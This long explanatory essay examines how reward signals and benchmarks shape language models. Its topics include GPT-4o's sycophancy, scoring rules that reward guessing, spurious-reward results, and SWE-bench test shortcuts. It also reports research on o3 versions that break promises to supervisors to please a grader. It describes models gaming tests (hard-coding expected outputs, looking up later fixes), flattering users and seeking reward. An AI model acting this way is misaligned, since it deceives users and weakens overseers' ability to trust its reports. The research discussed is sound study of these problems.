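When Bai and colleagues compared two reward models trained on separate halves of the data, they also found that larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Their test can reveal quirks that only one of the two models has, but not a mistake the raters made throughout, such as their liking for broken links, because both halves of the data contain it. Finding such a mistake requires new judgements from more careful people.

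### OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-4o

OpenAI published two explanations of the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after it withdrew the update, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were one of the ways it normally teaches its models. Only in the longer account of 2 May did it disclose that the update had added a new reward based on those clicks, which probably helped to weaken the main reward signal.

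Training can come to favour flattery without anyone changing the main signal, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the click signal has the rest, the frank answer wins 0.8 to 0.4. If the main signal's weight drops to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins 0.8 to 0.6.

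OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was yet part of the launch process. The tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception mainly tracked progress. The expert testers who felt uneasy talked about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI later called its decision to launch despite their unease "the wrong call".

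After a weekend of complaints, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage until it could restore the old model. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the metrics are good.

Coyne's distinction helps to explain the mistake. OpenAI writes that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, which treats a click as evidence about whether an answer was good. But a reward that goes up with every thumbs-up leaves no room for interpretation. In effect, this reward gave users' momentary reactions authority over the model without the users knowing.

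The case is weak evidence that careers have an influence, and neither account mentions them. The data supporting the launch were product metrics: clicks, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Improving ChatGPT's thumbs-up rate does little for a researcher's standing at conferences. Careers could still have played a part inside the company, since it is uncomfortable to oppose a launch based only on a feeling that something is off, especially if colleagues' yearly reviews depend on the launch. Finding out would require knowing whether anyone's performance goals included those metrics, and how the company treated the uneasy testers before and after they turned out to be right.

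### Agreement as a shortcut

Ordinary preference data can also teach flattery if raters keep choosing agreeable answers, as in the café example. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe agreement as a shortcut. A reward model that rewards agreement can predict the raters' choices fairly well without learning to recognise a good answer. It will look accurate on similar data but fail on questions where the better answer contradicts the user. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that real reward models favoured the user's mistake on some questions and the correction on others.

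Ye and colleagues propose penalising a reward model when its scores rise and fall with a known shortcut, such as agreement. Part of the penalty is the square of the correlation between the two, so a correlation of 0.6 adds 0.36 and a correlation of 0.2 adds only 0.04. They report that this made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data and made the models trained with them rely less on shortcuts.

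Somebody first has to name the shortcut and find a way to measure it. Lambert notes that length and formatting habits are comparatively easy to detect, but that some other biases come from human weaknesses that nobody thinks to mention in the raters' instructions. Agreement is also harder to penalise fairly than length, because users are often right. A reward model that learned to ignore agreement might give lower scores to answers that correctly confirm what the user said.

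Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might reduce sycophancy a little, but that eliminating it would require larger changes in how companies develop and train models. One such change would be to have raters judge advice once they know how it turned out. For the café owner that could take a year, but a typical contract for preference data lasts about six weeks.

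## Accuracy scores and the reward for guessing

A grader can score a factual question by comparing the reply with a known answer, but someone must first decide how many points to give for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". Most popular tests give none for either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this rule helps to explain why chatbots still make confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

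In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", one "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and the third named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

### The arithmetic of a guess

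Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model whose best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by giving it. If the model abstains, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know, it earns 0. So guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

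| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that, regardless of how it is tested, a model that learns to predict text well in pretraining will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but strangers' birthdays don't. In a simplified setting, the share of such facts that the model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appears only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of all birthdays wrong.

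That result covers only base models. Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching a model to abstain, and the scoring argument is an explanation of why it hasn't removed more.

### A price for mistakes

Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues want to do the same for models. Suppose an examiner wants an answer only when the model's confidence is above some threshold $t$. The examiner gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. A model with confidence $p$ can then expect to score

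$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is more than 0 only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. At 60 per cent confidence, answering earns $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90 per cent it earns $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, so the model should answer.

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on what the answer is for. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess freely when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

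They would add these statements to existing tests, because those are the ones people watch. They examined how ten such tests score uncertainty. Each test appears on a well-known leaderboard or has its own, and the ten include SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. An admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

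Nine out of ten probably overstates the problem a little. One of the nine is IFEval, where a task might be to write a 300-word summary without commas. "I don't know" would rarely be a sensible answer to such a task, so giving it no credit does no obvious harm.

### Why one more honesty test may change little

Adding an honesty test while leaving the old tests unchanged might not help. In an invented example, a model knows the answers to 60 of every 100 questions and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A leaderboard averages its scores on nine accuracy tests and one honesty test, which deducts a point for each mistake. Guessing would still raise the model's average, because it would gain more on the nine accuracy tests than it would lose on the honesty test.

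| | If the model guesses | If it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine accuracy tests | 68 | 60 |
| The honesty test | 36 | 60 |
| Average of all ten | 64.8 | 60 |

The honest version scores much higher on the honesty test but finishes almost five points behind on the leaderboard. If all ten tests deducted a point for each mistake, it would lead by 60 to 36. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes the same point about the hundreds of existing tests that measure only accuracy.

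A developer who teaches a model to abstain therefore loses rank on the tests that bring researchers credit. Kalai and colleagues tested part of this claim in February 2026 on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted; otherwise, the model abstained.

| Model | Accuracy without and with the check | Right minus wrong, without and with the check |
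|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 7, 14 |

The check made every model more reliable and lowered its accuracy score. When the questions included the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. But the check used at zero was different. The model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the gain there is not much evidence about caution.

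Kalai and colleagues have proved the arithmetic and documented the scoring rules, but the effect on developers is mostly an inference. Their experiment shows that a cautious technique would lower a headline score, but not that any laboratory has rejected such a technique for that reason. They say developers optimise scores throughout a model's development, which fits Lambert's account, but they don't discuss anybody's career.

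OpenAI, which has employed three of the four authors, is a partial counter-example. It released GPT-5-mini even though the model scored lower on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. The lost rank may also be easy to regain. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and beat o4-mini by 21.8 to 20.2 per cent. A developer that controls the wording of a test can therefore have a cautious model and a good score, but outside leaderboards usually choose their own wording.

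### Training a model to abstain

The reward in training doesn't have to copy the scoring rule of a public test. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with a different reward. They collected web pages relevant to each training question, and a second language model compared each answer with those pages. An answer received a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicted the pages and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" also received 1.

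The larger model's wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per cent on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and from 50.0 to 28.3 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It now abstained on 55 per cent of PopQA and 27.5 per cent of GPQA. This also reduced its right answers, from about 20 to 18 per cent on PopQA and from 49 to 44 per cent on GPQA. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess instead of abstaining, it did as well as before on both tests, so it had not lost any knowledge.

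Longer answers improved too. In biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same model with a more conventional reward, a language model's rating of an answer's overall quality. The rate of false claims in long answers then rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 out of 10. The comparison changes little besides the reward, so it is good evidence that the reward affects how often a model makes things up.

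The new reward has a weakness, because the least risky reply is one that says almost nothing. When Chen and colleagues loosened the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the model began to give very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training whenever a score on any of ten ability tests dropped by more than 10 per cent. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that ordinary benchmark scores limited how far even this training could go.

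Instructions can achieve some of the same effect without retraining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70 per cent confidence. It also asked them for a confidence estimate and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence.

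| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Right answers it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Full I-CALM instructions | 56% | 36% | 81% |

The vague instruction made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model, abstained on nearly every question. Stating the payoffs gave a better balance between answering and abstaining. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the three parts of the instructions.

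### Between 4 and 59 per cent

If public tests forced developers to train models that guess, the leading models should all guess a lot. AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures whether they do. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that never answered would score zero, and at launch only three of 36 models scored higher than that.

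Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or an abstention. In late 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, as Artificial Analysis reported in November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

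Google and OpenAI compete on many of the same accuracy tests, so those tests can't be forcing either company to build a model that guesses this often, though they may still encourage it. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction to abstain when unsure, and a model could learn to follow that instruction but still guess on tests without it. We would hope for a low guessing rate on this test from a model that adapts to stated rules, but that rate doesn't show what the model does when a user simply asks a question.

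The hallucination rate is also an imperfect measure of reckless guessing. A model that has 90 per cent confidence in every answer, and is right 90 per cent of the time, would sensibly answer all 100 questions in a test and get ten wrong. Since it never abstained, its hallucination rate would be 100 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 led AA-Omniscience in late 2026 with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. Those two figures imply that it got about 12 per cent of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent. The model with the best score therefore had nearly the same rate as GPT-6.2 Astra, because it was right so often that guessing took little off its score.

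### Once guessing counts in a headline score

AA-Omniscience now counts toward the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted score that combines several tests. The Decoder reports that version 4.0 of the index added it and dropped three older tests, including MMLU-Pro. In the version Artificial Analysis described in late 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience is worth 10 points out of 100, and a low hallucination rate is worth another 5.

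A model that gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong, and abstains on the rest, earns 5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate of 50 per cent. If it guessed on the remaining quarter and got a fifth of those right, its accuracy would rise to 55 per cent and its hallucination rate to 100 per cent, so its total would drop from 7.5 to 5.5. If all 15 points depended on accuracy, the same guesses would raise its total from 7.5 to 8.25.

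As a side effect, the formula can lower a very knowledgeable model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and abstains on 90. It earns 10.04 points. If it correctly answered ten of the questions it had skipped, it would earn 10.00, because its 120 mistakes would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

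Rates have fallen since the test came out. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score soon after the launch thanks to its accuracy, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains, but its hallucination rate was 88 per cent. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cut the rate by 38 points and led the Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar change at OpenAI, from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models then got worse, because Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the questions in October.)

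We would expect this if developers respond to whatever the headline score counts. But complaints from business customers about invented facts, or better methods found by researchers, could also explain it. Some models were fairly cautious before the test could have influenced anyone. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26 per cent at launch, although it answered just 16 per cent of the questions correctly.

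### Where the incentive theory falls short

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, agrees that benchmarks should give credit for abstaining but calls this "necessary, not sufficient". He points out that training for honesty has already reduced the problem in released models, even though the main leaderboards still give no credit for abstaining. He also distinguishes the reward used in training from the scores used to compare finished models. Changing a leaderboard affects training directly only if developers also train on that kind of test.

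Training models to reason seems to make them abstain less. Ravikumar cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which such training reduced abstention performance by 24 per cent on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models. In another study he cites, by Yin and colleagues, training on school mathematics made a model more likely to call software tools that weren't available, even though the training problems involved no tools. A model that learns to always produce an answer may therefore do so on tasks very different from those it was trained on.

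When Kalai and colleagues told the four leading models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for a mistake, the models abstained more, but all four still ended up with negative scores and would have done better by never answering. If guessing were only a sensible response to unpenalised mistakes, the announced penalty should have stopped it, so the models apparently also misjudge how likely they are to be right. Years of training on tests that never penalised overconfidence could have caused this, or it could be a limit on how well these models can estimate their own accuracy. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

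Users may share some of the blame. The Chatbot Arena voter who preferred the confident mistake about cake pans rewarded a guess, and no accuracy test was involved. A company that wants to please such users has a commercial reason to make its chatbot sound sure, while one that sells to law firms has a reason to make it sound less sure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. For ordinary questions, the developer has to pick a confidence threshold for them, even if every benchmark states its penalties.

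## Automatic checks and the choice of what to train

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model writes, and one training run can produce far more answers than people could read. Researchers therefore prefer tasks that a program can score. This preference narrows what they train models to do and makes some research much easier to publish.

### Why research gathered on mathematics and code

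*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the Ai2 model that Lambert helped build, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its usual name. For a problem whose answer is 42, a program extracts the model's final number and gives a fixed reward if it matches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model may solve the problem but write the answer in a form the program doesn't recognise, so many systems also simplify the algebra and reward the expected format.

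In GRPO, a popular training algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and three of eight are right, the average is 0.375. Each right answer is 0.625 above the average and becomes more likely, while each wrong one is 0.375 below it and becomes less likely. Nobody has to rate an answer or train a reward model.

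Research that uses automatic checks is cheap. Even a small contract for preference data costs about half a million dollars, whereas anyone can download MATH and GSM8K, two collections of mathematics problems with answers. A doctoral student can train a small public model on them and report the result on a test that reviewers already know. A student who wants chatbots to be franker with café owners has no answer key and no standard test on which to report results.

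Ross Taylor told Lambert on Interconnects that the field concentrates far too much on mathematics and code. He also thinks people build the wrong training tasks, such as puzzles and games, when they should start from the ability they want a model to gain. He considers most open research on reasoning since DeepSeek's R1 unhelpful, because the groups doing it lack the computing power to see what matters.

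Companies have a commercial reason to train models on code, since programmers pay for such models. University groups have nothing to sell, but a small budget would lead them to use cheap checks whether or not they cared about publishing.

### Sutskever and Patel on the evals

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, discussed the choice of training tasks in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but failed at simple things. He described asking a model to fix a bug, which it did, but it introduced a second one. When he pointed out the second bug, the model brought back the first.

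His explanation starts with pretraining, where developers used all the text they could get and hardly had to choose what to train on. With reinforcement learning, they have to choose. From what he hears, all the companies have teams that keep producing new training tasks, known as environments. The teams want the model to score well when it comes out, so they consider which training would help and "take inspiration from the evals". He thinks they do this inadvertently.

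Patel replied that he liked the idea that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers", because they focus too much on the evals. (Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend.) The wording is Patel's, though people often credit it to Sutskever, who moved on without endorsing or rejecting it.

Sutskever's account also depends on models generalising poorly. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more.

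If contest training made a model a better programmer in general, copying the evals would do little harm. Suppose the training raises a model's contest score by 20 points. If four-fifths of that gain carried over to ordinary work, the model would improve there by 16 points. If only a tenth carried over, it would improve by 2 points, but its contest score at launch would be the same.

Sutskever was speaking from hearsay about his competitors, but written sources support part of what he said. Lambert describes a public hub, run by the company Prime Intellect, with more than 2,500 environments that double as evals. He expects training and evaluation to increasingly share the same code. *Tulu 3* took a training method that others had used only for mathematics and extended it "to cover multiple evaluations". Neither source mentions careers, and a company wants good launch scores as much as its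 researchers do.

### What thirty questions can tell

The AIME, an American mathematics contest, became a favourite test for reasoning models. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which suits an automatic check, and new questions come out every year. But there are only 30 of them a year. For a model that gets half of such questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

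or about 9 percentage points. A model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent could easily score 41 or 59. On a test of 500 questions the standard error would be 2.2 points.

Some of this noise comes from the choice of contest questions, and some from the model, which may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured the noise from the model by running nine models 20 times each on the same questions. On the small tests, scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs.

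The winner's curse is much stronger on a test as short as AIME. If a researcher published the best of ten runs of a model with a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, she would report about 64 per cent on average, 14 points too high. Few people would do that knowingly. It is much easier to make a similar mistake without noticing, and a deadline gives researchers a strong reason to do so. They change a setting before each run, stop when the score looks good, and credit the last change.

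Averaging 32 runs would cut the noise for this imaginary model from 9.1 points to 1.6. Lambert reports that when Ai2 averaged 32 runs on the 2024 AIME, repeated measurements had a standard deviation of only 0.54. A handful of runs may not be enough, since the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can look different. It also found that most models did much worse on the contests of 1994 and 2025 than on those of other years, and rerunning the test can't correct for an unusually hard or easy year.

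### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small public model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, still rose. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who later criticised the work, quote these gains from the paper's first version.

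| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 28.8 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 |
| A wrong answer | 24.6 |
| The right answer, with one training problem | 24.4 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| The expected format | 16.4 |

A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model could have reported a gain of 20 points and believed the reward worked. The same rewards often produced no gain in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Taylor said he would pick a Qwen model if he wanted to write a new paper on reasoning, so many published methods may have been tested only on the model on which a bad method is hardest to detect.

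Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's limit on how far an update can move the probability of each piece of text, for example 20 per cent up or down. A piece with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72, where the algorithm stops pushing it down, but it can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards push it both ways equally often, but the limits block only downward pushes, so whatever the model already tended to write becomes more common. Qwen tended to reason by writing program code without running it, and this habit rose from 65 per cent of answers to over 90 per cent.

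Lambert, one of the paper's authors, says in his lecture that only contamination of the base model can explain the result. There is good evidence that contamination played a part. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

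"Only" is too strong, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on prompts containing an instruction to solve a mathematics problem followed by random text, and rewarded its replies by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. The random text contained no answers to remember, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. The effect depended on keeping the instruction, and the pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) also offers an explanation for gains without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

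Chandak and colleagues examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, that had each drawn from 50,000 to 500,000 or more views on X. In most of them, the reported score for the model before training was well below the official or standardised figure. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the original model did under proper testing. The poor starting scores could have come from an unsuitable answer format, the wrong sampling settings or too short a limit on answers, and the training may mostly have taught the models to handle these problems.

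*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues' follow-up, supports this. It reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with one they call spurious raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent without any training. That is close to the gain from random rewards.

The film recommendation papers that Rendle and colleagues examined had much the same fault. None of this shows that anyone did it on purpose, but the claims had brought their authors a lot of attention before the check appeared. A paper reporting that better settings help would probably have brought much less. The field also rewards warnings. *Spurious Rewards*, which urges researchers to test their methods on several families of models, appeared at ICML, a leading conference, in 2026.

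Correct rewards do matter. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment on an uncontaminated benchmark, where only correct rewards produced stable gains.

### Passing the tests and fixing the program

SWE-bench Verified scores a model's solution by running the software project's own tests on it. OpenAI introduced this version of the benchmark in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

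An automatic check that rejects a correct solution lowers the model's score. If developers also use such checks as rewards, they train the model to guess what the test's author had in mind. Suppose a user complains that a calendar accepts 31 February. The project's own fix shows the message "invalid date", and its test checks for those words. A model that makes the calendar show "no such date" has solved the problem but fails the test.

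Tests can also pass work they shouldn't. Lambert lists shortcuts that people have caught models taking, such as writing the expected outputs directly into the code. In 24 per cent of its SWE-bench attempts, one open model searched the project's history for the fix its programmers had later made.

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may reject even an honest solution that passes every test. It may repeat code that exists elsewhere in the project, change unrelated files, or be too tangled for the next programmer to follow. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change on whether a maintainer would accept it. In a comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on this benchmark, at 49.1 per cent.

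Scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached about 79 per cent, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure how much the tests missed. Measuring that would require grading the same changes both ways.

OpenAI's retreat shows that a company will abandon a famous benchmark, even one it helped create. It probably gave up little, since the leading models' scores were by then too close to tell apart. The new standard is closer to what programmers want from a colleague. It is also harder to turn into a reward, because a test suite runs automatically, while a maintainer has to spend time judging the work or another model has to imitate the maintainer's judgment.

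### Models that side with the grader

A model trained for long enough against automatic graders may learn to work out what they reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A program that spun in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. A model that could fake its test results but refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves well.

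Such a model is hard to recognise because it acts like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training.

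They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it.

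| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the documents had covered only the grader, a copy might have inferred that OpenAI wanted whatever the grader rewarded, and followed the grader to please OpenAI. Because the documents also describe OpenAI's conflicting wishes, a copy that follows the grader goes against the company.

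The team repeated the comparison with harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions again sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please one party, and the method identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, gives a simpler example in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number, a stray note in the data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

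These versions of o3 were never released to the public, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The trend may also not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, and did not find it. Olmo 3 was trained differently, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that automatic rewards don't always have this effect.

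Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose, for example, that a team can run 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded 1,000 times, and so can the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the team spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each special trick can be rewarded only 10 times, while the general habit can still be rewarded 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gives a similar result. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more variety it needs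 to overtake the special tricks, but with enough variety even a very rare habit can do so.

No researcher earns credit for a model that breaks its promises, so nobody set out to reward this trait. Career incentives could still contribute indirectly if they lead researchers to rely more on automatic graders than they otherwise would. This link is an inference, since Højmark and colleagues did not compare automatic graders with other kinds of reward. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to expand this training, whatever researchers' career incentives are.

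### Widening what gets rewarded

Even so, mathematics and code are worth learning, because people need working software and correct proofs. Lambert's lecture cites measurements by the evaluation group METR, in which the length of the tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles roughly every seven months. The ability to complete longer tasks is useful to customers and also makes for impressive results. Much of the training that Sutskever complained about has probably made models better at real work, even if benchmark scores exaggerate the improvement.

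This reply is convincing about what developers chose to train, but it doesn't cover what they left out. For that, they have begun to use rubrics, which are written grading criteria for a specific request. A language model judges the reply against them. For the café plan, a rubric might give 5 points for noticing that the village is too small and 3 for suggesting a cheap way to test demand, and deduct 2 for praise without a reason. Taylor says that rubrics were the driving force behind projects like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, and that they deserve more attention.

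*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) takes another approach that needs no judge. It treats a model's reasoning as good if that reasoning makes a reference answer more probable. A program doesn't need to decide whether two long answers match, but someone still has to supply a good reference answer.

Both methods shift the choice of what to train to whoever writes the criteria or the reference answer. A team that takes its rubrics from a popular benchmark will still be chasing that benchmark. Patel suggested on the podcast that developers could make up for poor generalisation by adding many new kinds of graded task, but if Apollo Research's theory is right, that variety would also favour models that look for what the grader rewards. Developers would then need to test for reward-seeking during training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend.

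Broader tasks are also expensive. The professionals who write tasks for GDPval, a test of office work, have an average of 14 years' experience, and Lambert says paying such experts has become the main new cost of evaluation. A thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000. Companies can pay that if their customers want the result. University researchers have less commercial reason to stay with mathematics and code, but they are the least able to pay for broader tasks.

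## Safety research and its own measures of success

Safety researchers try to stop models from doing things like deceiving users or helping someone build a weapon. Like other researchers, they need papers, grants and jobs, and they have their own benchmarks. This gives them reason to care about scores, even though many chose the field because they worried about what other developers neglect.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

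Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether those benchmarks measure anything that an ordinary exam doesn't. They ranked 26 chat models by general ability, using a weighted combination of 12 tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, and compared this order with the order on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which, if no models tie, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

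Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the correlation is 0.8. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
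| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
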